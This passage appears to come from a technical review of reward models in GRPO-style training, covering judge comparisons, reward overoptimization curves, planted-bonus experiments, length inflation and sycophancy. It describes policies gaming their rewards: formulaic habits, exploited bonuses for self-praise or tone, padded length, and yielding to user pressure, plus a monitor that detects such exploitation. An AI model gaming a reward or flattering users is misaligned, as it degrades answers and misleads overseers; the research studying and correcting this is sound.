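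The experiment changed the judge and the algorithm together, so it cannot show which of them helped. BRPO's lead over GRPO was also smaller, at 3.93 to 3.69, when both policies started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. Human raters called 120 of 166 cases equal, and preferred the BRPO version in 28 and the GRPO version in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

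### ArenaRL and the noise in near-equal scores

Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring responses one at a time fails as a policy improves, because the responses become uniformly good and a language model judge gives them all similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. They took the responses to one query and had the judge score each of them repeatedly. The scores for a single response varied about as much as the scores of different responses did. Since the judge's randomness also contributes to the variation between responses, little of that variation can come from real differences in quality.

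The illustration covers only one query, and it measures a kind of randomness that an ordinary reward model doesn't have. A developer could reduce this randomness by averaging several scores for each response, without comparing responses. Comparisons have an additional benefit only if the judge detects differences between two responses side by side that it misses when it scores them separately. If the responses are equally good, a knockout tournament still ranks them from first to last, and the policy is trained on a random order.

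ArenaRL's results are nevertheless strong. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to plan trips using maps, search and timetables, then had two language models compare its plans with those of a stronger commercial model. Excluding ties, Qwen3-8B won 41.8% of the comparisons after training with ArenaRL and 16.4% after training with GRPO, which was no more than it had won before reinforcement learning. On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6. But ArenaRL's judge was given the policy's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, while GRPO's judge was given only the answer. One of the two evaluators, Qwen3-Max, had also been the judge during training.

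The researchers also compared five tournament formats with groups of eight.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each response against one fixed response | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random pairings | 14 | 30.2% |
| Knockout with seeding | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The fifth format, a Swiss-system tournament that pairs responses with equal records, reached 28.3%. Seeding performed nearly as well as comparing all pairs and needed half as many comparisons. The simplest format achieved most of the gain.

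Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test of comparing against scoring in *ArenaFlow*, a follow-up to ArenaRL. They trained the same model on the same travel tasks with GRPO, BRPO and Pref-GRPO. All three started from the same kind of supervised training, used the same judge model and judged only the final answers. GRPO won 16.4% of the comparisons, BRPO 25.8% and Pref-GRPO 32.2%, so using the judge to compare answers was far more effective than using it to score them. But Pref-GRPO made 960 judge calls where GRPO made 128. A version of GRPO that averaged seven scores per answer would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra calls.

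### Averaging many comparisons

Repeating comparisons makes a ranking more accurate if the judge's errors are independent. A judge that picks the better of two responses 60% of the time would then be right 73% of the time in a majority vote of nine. In practice, errors are often not independent. With eight votes, the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' judge on creative writing rose from 57.5% to 59.2%, compared with about 66% if its errors had been independent. Most of its errors evidently recurred from one vote to the next, and adding votes does not remove such errors.

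Averaging win rates over repeated rounds of comparisons can also reveal a tie, which a single ranking cannot. Suppose four responses are equally good, so that each is equally likely to win any comparison. After one round of all six comparisons, their win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.29, not far below the 0.37 of a group with a clear order. After 16 rounds, the tied group's standard deviation falls to about 0.07, because every response wins about half the time, while the ordered group's stays at 0.37. Subtracting the mean from these win rates would correctly produce a small update for the tied group and a large one for the ordered group. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Pref-GRPO does, removes this benefit by making the two updates equally large.

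Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested repetition directly in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, using groups of eight responses and a larger Qwen model as the judge. Their method repeats a knockout tournament several times with random pairings and adds up each response's wins. It then rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1 and applies GRPO's formula. Each knockout takes seven comparisons, so four repeats take 28, the same number as comparing every pair once.

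| Reward | Score after the first pass through the data | Score after the second |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| All pairs, once | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 knockouts | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Comparisons did much better than a single overall score, but repeating them did not help consistently. Three knockouts gave the best result after the first pass and the worst of the five after the second. If averaging were the main influence, scores should rise steadily and then level off, so much of the difference between these rows is probably variation between training runs. A version that scored each criterion separately and standardized the scores before adding them matched comparing all pairs after the second pass, at 50.7. The same Qwen model was the judge in both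 training and evaluation, so some of the gains may reflect its preferences rather than better reports.

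## How reward overoptimization unfolds during training

Changing the divisor or comparing responses directly can limit the influence of a reward model's random errors, but systematic errors remain. The policy learns these more thoroughly the longer it trains, which leads to reward overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after the responses' true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

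### The curve measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments to track quality throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against one of the smaller reward models and recorded the scores from both that model and the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose to a peak and then fell.

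If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score follows this formula closely:

gain in gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes how useful the reward model is at the start, and β how quickly that usefulness declines as the policy moves away from its starting point. Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β·d. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to a divergence of 20 and raises the gain to 1.79. In either case, the gain falls to zero once the divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the formula also approximates how quality changes during training.

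Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

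Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not produce better responses at any given divergence from the initial policy. They compare its effect to early stopping, because the penalty halts the policy partway along the same curve it would follow without one. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they tested only PPO's form of the penalty. DeepSeek limited exposure to preference rewards more directly, by using them only in a late stage of R1's training.

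The researchers also saw quality peak and then fall without reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As n increased, quality followed a slightly different formula from the one for reinforcement learning. They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

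Similar declines have since appeared with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language-model judge scored medical answers against lists of criteria. The trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its training score kept rising, to 72%. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found the same divergence in image generators trained with two adaptations of GRPO. From about the middle of training, the models rendered requested text more accurately while the rest of the image deteriorated.

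### Why quality turns down

Random errors alone would not normally make quality fall. Gao and colleagues show this for a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much true quality:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

In the earlier two-prompt example, the figure is 0.96 for the story prompt and 0.20 for the rephrasing prompt. Both are positive, so quality would keep rising with the score, though sometimes very slowly.

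Quality falls only if the reward model's errors depend on what the policy writes. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy starts to write text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to this shift and interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as greater robustness.

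An inaccurate reward model does not always cause overoptimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so selecting by its scores cannot systematically lower quality. The damage depends on whether the errors favor responses that training can easily make more common.

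Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses should reduce such errors. If a developer divides the same total distance into k equal stages and retrains before each, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an additional gain of β·d·log k. Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes experiments with broadly consistent results, in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization but each round helped less than the one before.

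### How the peak depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They prove that, in a simplified setting, no method of learning from M comparisons can raise average quality by more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt.

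The formula combines two limits. Shifting the policy by a divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about other responses. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the best of n normally distributed values exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log n).

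Suppose p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the data support a gain of at most 2.3σ, and a divergence of 2.6 is enough to reach that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit rises to 4.2σ, and a divergence of 8.7 is enough to reach it. Five hundred times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that a developer should increase the allowed divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing more divergence than that risks overoptimization without increasing the guaranteed gain.

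They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller ones trained on its preferences. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at each size. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and the advantage of √(log M) over it was statistically clear only for the two larger reward models. The relationship also held when they added enough randomness to the preferences to reverse a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

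The theory treats responses as unrelated to one another, whereas a real reward model learns features that many responses share. Generalizing from these shared features produces both the reward model's benefits and its systematic errors. The bound also limits how high quality can go but does not predict that quality will fall. Aouad and colleagues selected among responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a developer cannot use these values of K to decide when to stop a GRPO run. The finding that the peak grows slowly with more data is more likely to carry over to GRPO.

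### What group-relative training adds

GRPO reinforces any response that scores above its group's average, however bad the group is. *CoRPO* (2025) describes how, when a language model gives partial credit on tasks with right and wrong answers, GRPO reinforces the responses with the smallest penalties even if every response in the group is wrong.

GRPO compares each response only with others from the current policy, so its updates contain no information about a decline in overall quality during training. Suppose four stories have true qualities of 6, 6, 7 and 8 at step 100, and four later stories have qualities of 3, 3, 4 and 5. Even with a perfect reward model, the advantages would be the same in both groups.

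This differs from PPO less than it seems, because PPO's value network also adapts to the current policy's average reward, only more gradually. Comparing new responses with old ones would not solve the problem, because the reward model's scores rise during overoptimization and the worse stories would look like improvements. A developer also cannot simply withhold reinforcement from responses below a fixed score, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero.

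Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a more distinctive effect. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt tend to become more alike in quality, but the reward model's errors may not shrink. As before, the table splits the average squared advantage into a part due to quality and a part due to error, this time with the error variance held at 0.04 while the variance of true quality falls.

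| Variance of true quality | With division: quality, error | Without division: quality, error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.01, 0.04 |

Without the division, the contribution of error stays constant while the total shrinks from 1.04 to 0.05. The KL penalty does not shrink, so it increasingly holds the policy in place. With the division, the total stays at 1 and the contribution of error grows twentyfold, so the reward keeps pushing the policy at full strength even when most of what remains is error. This may have contributed to GRPO's fast-growing divergence in the REINFORCE++ chat experiment, although the algorithms compared there differed in several ways.

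### Two hundred steps of counseling and fiction

The division can make overoptimization worse, but overoptimization also occurs without it. Baldo and colleagues subtracted only the group's mean when they trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks. The first was writing the next reply in a counseling conversation, scored by a Bradley–Terry model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The second was writing short stories, scored by a public reward model trained on readers' preferences. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The total of 6,400 prompts was smaller than either dataset, so repeated practice on the same prompts is unlikely to explain the results.

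The researchers estimated true quality with two separate benchmarks. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients and rates the counselor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates 96 stories, with a maximum score of 100. The language model GLM 5.2 was the judge for both.

The reward model's score rose throughout training in both tasks, but the counseling score on MindEval fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end, and the story score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. About half of the counseling decline came from one criterion, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Its average dropped from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 over the last 50 steps as the policy settled into a few habits, while clinical accuracy slipped only from 3.66 to 3.54.

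Those habits included the "Okay" openings and "galactic" stories described earlier. By the end of training, the average counseling reply had more than four of the faults that the researchers' method later identified, almost three times as many as at the start. Habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy wrote before its stories, even though the reward model did not score that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

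Baldo and colleagues did not run a version with the division, so their results do not show how much it would have added.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model but adds penalties for the habits it encourages. The list of penalties changes as the policy does:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 groups, with their scores and a label showing whether each was above its group's average.
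2. It looks for faults in the above-average responses, since training already discourages the others. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two groups.
3. A second check discards proposals that overlap with an existing penalty. Each round adds at most one.
4. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current list, and each fault it finds lowers the reward by 0.5.
5. When none of the sampled responses has a particular fault any longer, the method removes that penalty from the list. It can return later.

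Suppose one counseling reply scores 1.3 but has two listed faults, and another scores 0.9 with none. The faults lower the first reply's reward to 0.3, so training now favors the second. The proposals run in the background without delaying training, though checking every response takes more compute.

The method found 20 faults in counseling and 15 in fiction. Counseling faults included asking several questions at once (step 37) and offering the patient a menu of options (step 97). Fiction faults included fragments of garbled text (step 15) and stakes that escalate to a cosmic scale (step 40). Rare faults disappeared within a few steps of being listed, while the most common ones persisted at low rates.

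| | Benchmark peak | Benchmark at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties raised the peak and removed most of the later decline, although both scores still slipped by the end. The reward model gave the better policies lower scores.

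GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so its scores could have favored the method. The researchers therefore had two other language models rate the same counseling conversations. These judges put the method's advantage late in training at 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45. There were no human raters, and the comparison uses only one training run per method for each task. The largest improvement was on formulaic language, which many of the penalties target directly, but scores on the other four criteria rose too.

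Penalties also apply to responses one at a time, while many of these habits are harmful only when widespread. For example, one fiction penalty covers stories that turn a whole society into a metaphor for an emotion, which a good writer might do on purpose. The method can respond to a habit only after it has appeared, and only if the proposing model recognizes it as a fault.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

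Baldo and colleagues also tried two more conventional remedies. One was to train a policy on longer exchanges, because a reward model that scores isolated replies cannot detect that every reply begins the same way. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model received the earlier replies as input when scoring each one. The reward was the average of these scores. The MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward increased, and several of the same habits appeared, including stacked questions.

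The other remedy was to correct the reward model. The researchers built about 15,000 new preference pairs from responses produced in the earlier training and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred response had a high score and no listed faults, and the rejected response had at least one listed fault. A policy trained with the new reward model still improved at first and then declined, but most of the faults that emerged were different. One of them, closing a conversation with a single word such as "Night," was the opposite of the earlier padding.

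Retraining the reward model barely changed its agreement with held-out human preferences (78.48% before, 78.61% after), even though the policy learned largely different habits. Retraining removed some known errors, but the policy found others. Regular updates during training might have done better than this single round of retraining.

### When exploitation starts

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) put a known error into the reward, because the errors in an ordinary reward model are not known in advance. A language-model judge scored responses against a list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if a response had a particular irrelevant feature. The researchers could then track the original score and the bonus separately.

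In one study, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with specific constraints. They ran four experiments on each dataset, each with a reward bonus for a different feature: certain words, a friendly tone, a fixed format or self-praise. They considered exploitation to have started at the step when the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses.

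| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly tone | – | Did not occur |
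| HealthBench | Fixed format | – | Did not occur |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses early in training. A value below 1 means it was more common among unsuccessful ones. Exploitation generally began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task spreads a feature that often accompanies good answers, giving the policy more chances to discover the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and the feature with the highest ratio was only the third to be exploited.

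They think the two remaining features were too rare in their datasets for the policy to find. Rarity matters partly because advantages are measured relative to the group's mean, so a bonus affects them only if some responses in the group receive it and others do not. If one response in a hundred has the feature, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain responses both with and without it, compared with 57% if one in ten has it. An error in the reward model can therefore have almost no effect for hundreds of steps and then spread quickly, so a lack of early problems is not evidence that the reward model is safe.

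The size of the bonus affected when exploitation began. On HealthBench, exploitation of certain words started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. On VerInstruct, however, the fixed format's share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% regardless of the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. GRPO may also have contributed because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which cancels the size of the bonus when the scores differ mainly because of it.

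Late exploitation substantially reduced performance on HealthBench. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. On Arena-Hard, some of the exploiting policies scored at least as well as the policy trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's language-model judge rewarded some of the same features. A developer who relies on such a benchmark could miss the problem.

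Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect exploitation from the training records alone, without seeing the separate bonus. A monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six cases. An agent that could compare early and late responses, form a hypothesis and search for the point of change detected all six, and located that point with an average error of 20 steps. Each search cost about five cents.

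## Response length and other exploited features

Many of the habits that policies learn from a reward model, such as the "galactic" stories, are peculiar to that model, but longer responses are common across reward models. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher because the people who label preference data tend to choose them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a finding that always choosing the longer response matches about 57% of the human choices in two public preference datasets. Some of this preference is justified, since a longer answer often contains more information. In one study the paper cites, balancing the training data by length lowered reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer.

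Even a slight preference for length in the reward model can dominate a group's advantages. Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and the reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens. The longest answer then scores 0.3 points higher than the shortest, which implies a 57% chance that a person prefers it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the advantages range from −1.34 to +1.34. Without that division, they would range from −0.15 to +0.15 and would still favor length.

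Length is also easier to exploit than most features. Responses to the same prompt almost always differ in length, so a reward model that favors length influences training from the first step. In the experiments with planted bonuses, the policy never exploited two of the features, apparently because they were too rare. GRPO's original loss adds to the problem by averaging over each response's tokens, which penalizes a bad 800-token answer half as much per token as an equally bad 400-token one.

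### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose a remedy called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR3. It multiplies each response's reward R by a factor that falls as the response gets longer:

R̂ = R · 1 / (1 + α · ℓ / mean ℓ)

Here ℓ is the response's length, mean ℓ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the correction. With the chosen α of 0.33, the factor is 0.86 for a response half as long as the average, 0.75 for one of average length, and 0.60 for one twice as long. Using the group's average instead of a fixed limit allows longer answers to prompts that need them.

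The more obvious method is to subtract a penalty for length, or equivalently to add a bonus for brevity. A policy can then earn reward by writing short answers even if they are bad. For example, if a poor answer has a reward of 0.1 and half the average length, and a better one has a reward of 0.25 and 1.5 times the average length, their length factors are 0.86 and 0.67. Adding these factors to the rewards gives the poor answer the higher score, 0.96 compared with 0.92 for the better one. Multiplying the rewards by the factors keeps the better answer ahead, with 0.17 compared with 0.09, because brevity then raises a low reward only slightly.

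Multiplication requires a reward with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. If two answers both had a raw score of −5, these factors would change the scores to −4.3 for the short answer and −3.3 for the long one, so the correction would favor length. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt:

R = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

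The stated reason for this step is training stability, but the step also makes every reward positive. Under the Bradley–Terry model, R is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly undoes the protection for low-scoring groups. If every response in a group has the same reward, whether 0.9 or 0.1, that reward cancels and the advantages depend only on length. The formula therefore limits the influence of length only when the responses also differ in reward.

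Li and colleagues chose the largest α for which a response with the group's highest reward and average length would almost always have a nonnegative advantage early in training. A much larger value, 1.0, made responses far shorter but eliminated much of the improvement in quality.

They tested the method on the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model.

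| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard length in tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

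Standard GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard. GR3 left their length almost unchanged and raised the Arena-Hard score slightly more than standard GRPO did, so the extra text had contributed little. For Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 6.

The chat experiments did not include an additive penalty, so they show that controlling length helped but not that multiplication was the reason. However, Li and colleagues report that additive penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

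*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) used a simpler correction, dividing the reward model's score by the square root of the response's length. It also replaced GRPO's objective. It computes the log ratio of each response's probabilities under the current and reference policies, standardizes these log ratios within the group, and trains the policy to make them match the standardized rewards. Responses still grew much longer than with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average length on AlpacaEval was 4,291, compared with 2,203 for GRPO and 1,989 before training.

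One possible reason is that the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, which Wang notes implicitly favors longer responses. Another is that dividing a negative score by the square root of the length favors longer responses, a problem that GR3 avoids by making every reward positive. GIFT's win rate on AlpacaEval was still higher than GRPO's after correction for length, at 48.8% against 35.3%. The objective also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of dividing by length.

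### Length that the reward model never scores

Responses can also grow longer in a part that the reward model does not read. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes this happening in a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. NVIDIA used a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its scores, and built it by training Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with GRPO to match annotated ratings. The reward model reads two answers to the same prompt, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

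The policy generated 16 responses per prompt. NVIDIA arranged them in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of position bias. A response's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If two compared responses tie on helpfulness, the ranking score breaks the tie. For example, two responses rated 4 with a ranking score of 3 get 4.5 and 3.5.

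Responses grew quickly during training, mostly because the reasoning got longer. The reward model received only the final answers, so it could not have favored longer reasoning directly. NVIDIA distinguishes this growth from reward hacking and compares it to DeepSeek-R1 learning to reason longer to earn more reward. It also notes, however, that most chat prompts do not need extensive reasoning.

NVIDIA's remedy adds a length bonus to the base reward. Within each group, the shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the weights in between decrease linearly with length. The trainer subtracts the group's average weight, so that the bonuses add up to zero, and multiplies the result by 0.5. It does the same for the length of the final answer.

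| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning length in tokens | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Answer length in tokens | 300 | 200 | 600 | 500 |
| Reasoning weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reasoning bonus | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Answer bonus | +0.125 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Final reward | 3.375 | 3.875 | 3.625 | 4.125 |
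| GRPO advantage without the bonus | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| GRPO advantage with the bonus | −1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | +1.34 |

The best response stays first despite having the longest reasoning, and the worst stays last despite having the shortest. In the middle, B overtakes C because it is almost as good and much shorter. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a further bonus of 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, and the response with the shortest answer gets another 0.5 on the same condition. Here A has the shortest reasoning and B the shortest answer, but neither has a high enough base reward to get the bonus.

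Making the bonuses sum to zero keeps the average reward comparable during training but does not affect GRPO's advantages, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway. The scale matters more, because the bonuses for the shortest and longest reasoning always differ by 0.5 points, even if their lengths are 1,000 and 1,001 tokens. This magnifies trivial differences in length just as per-group scaling magnifies trivial differences in score. GR3 divides by the average length instead, so its factor is nearly the same for two such responses.

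NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy, a counterexample to the argument against additive penalties. Li and colleagues had tried a similar penalty, taken from the Kimi k1.5 model, on mathematics, and training collapsed. The type of reward may explain the difference. When a verifier gives every response in a group the same score, their rewards differ only by length, whereas NVIDIA's reward model rarely scores them all equally.

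### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the user's view regardless of the evidence. As with length, the bias comes from the preference data. Lamparth and colleagues cite research finding that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) argue that a single preference score mixes two faults. A model may abandon a correct answer because the user insists, or it may ignore the evidence in the prompt altogether. They replaced the preference reward with one designed to detect each fault. For each of 800 questions, they wrote two background texts supporting opposite conclusions and generated an answer with each text and no pressure from the user. They then added a user who always argued for the same conclusion, speaking as a student, an expert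 or a Nobel laureate. An entailment model, a network that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, compared the policy's new answers with the earlier ones.

The reward combines five terms:

- **Pressure resistance:** one minus the probability that the response contradicts the answer given without pressure.
- **Context fidelity:** the probability that the answer given without pressure entails the response.
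- **Position consistency:** the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction, used only when the evidence opposes the user.
- **Agreement penalty:** a deduction for hedging and for supporting the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness:** a term for mathematics and physics, with the same formula as context fidelity.

The last term therefore adds weight to context fidelity for factual questions and does not measure anything separate. The agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user, so other terms must outweigh it for the policy to agree when it should.

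The first GRPO version collapsed. By step 400, responses had shrunk to an average of fewer than 60 tokens, often a single hedging sentence, and the KL divergence had reached 0.74. Mohsin and colleagues explain that these responses all received similar rewards, so the reward differences that produce the gradient disappeared. This explains why the policy stopped improving, but not why its answers became short. The pressure-resistance term is a likely cause, because a vague sentence contradicts almost nothing and can score close to 1.

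Three changes fixed the collapse: the policy first learned to imitate the answers given without pressure, any response under 60 words received a reward of zero, and the KL coefficient was 0.2, five times the value in DeepSeekMath. Responses then averaged about 271 tokens. The imitation stage alone made the policy more sycophantic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of opinion answers that held firm against the Nobel laureate fell from 89% to 74% after imitation, then rose to 95% after GRPO.

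SycophancyEval, a separate benchmark, is a better test because it includes forms of pressure that were absent from training. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of sycophantic responses fell from 71.5% to 55.0% after training, and four other models improved by similar amounts, but the models still gave way in more than half of these cases. They remained about as susceptible to pressure based on the user's emotional investment in an opinion, and they got no better at questioning a false premise or a user's moral conduct. The study shows that a targeted reward can reduce sycophancy, but it includes no comparison with GRPO on an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from splitting the reward into five terms.

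Mohsin and colleagues also removed the reward terms one at a time. Removing the agreement penalty raised the measure of generic agreement from 0 to 0.29 but barely changed the other measures, and removing pressure resistance mainly affected the measure of pressure. These measures use the same entailment model as the reward, so they show that the policy learned what each term rewards, but not whether independent judges would notice the difference.

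### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that such targeted corrections can move the problem to another feature, which they call reward bias substitution. A reward model favors several correlated features at once. For example, reward models tend to favor confident answers, and hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty gives the policy another reason to leave out its hedges, whether or not it knows the answer.

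They use a simple model to show how the result depends on the starting policy. Each response has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, and the reward model's score is the sum of the three. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 among the reference policy's responses. For a policy trained to the optimum of the standard objective, removing length from the score changes another feature's average by

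−(correlation of that feature with length) / β

Suppose β is 1, and the length of the reference policy's responses has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality. Removing length then raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.3. If the correlation with quality were −0.3, removing length would raise quality by 0.3 instead.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from a harmful one, even if the test has access to true quality. The corrected reward model is identical in both cases, and the outcome depends on what a particular policy writes after training.

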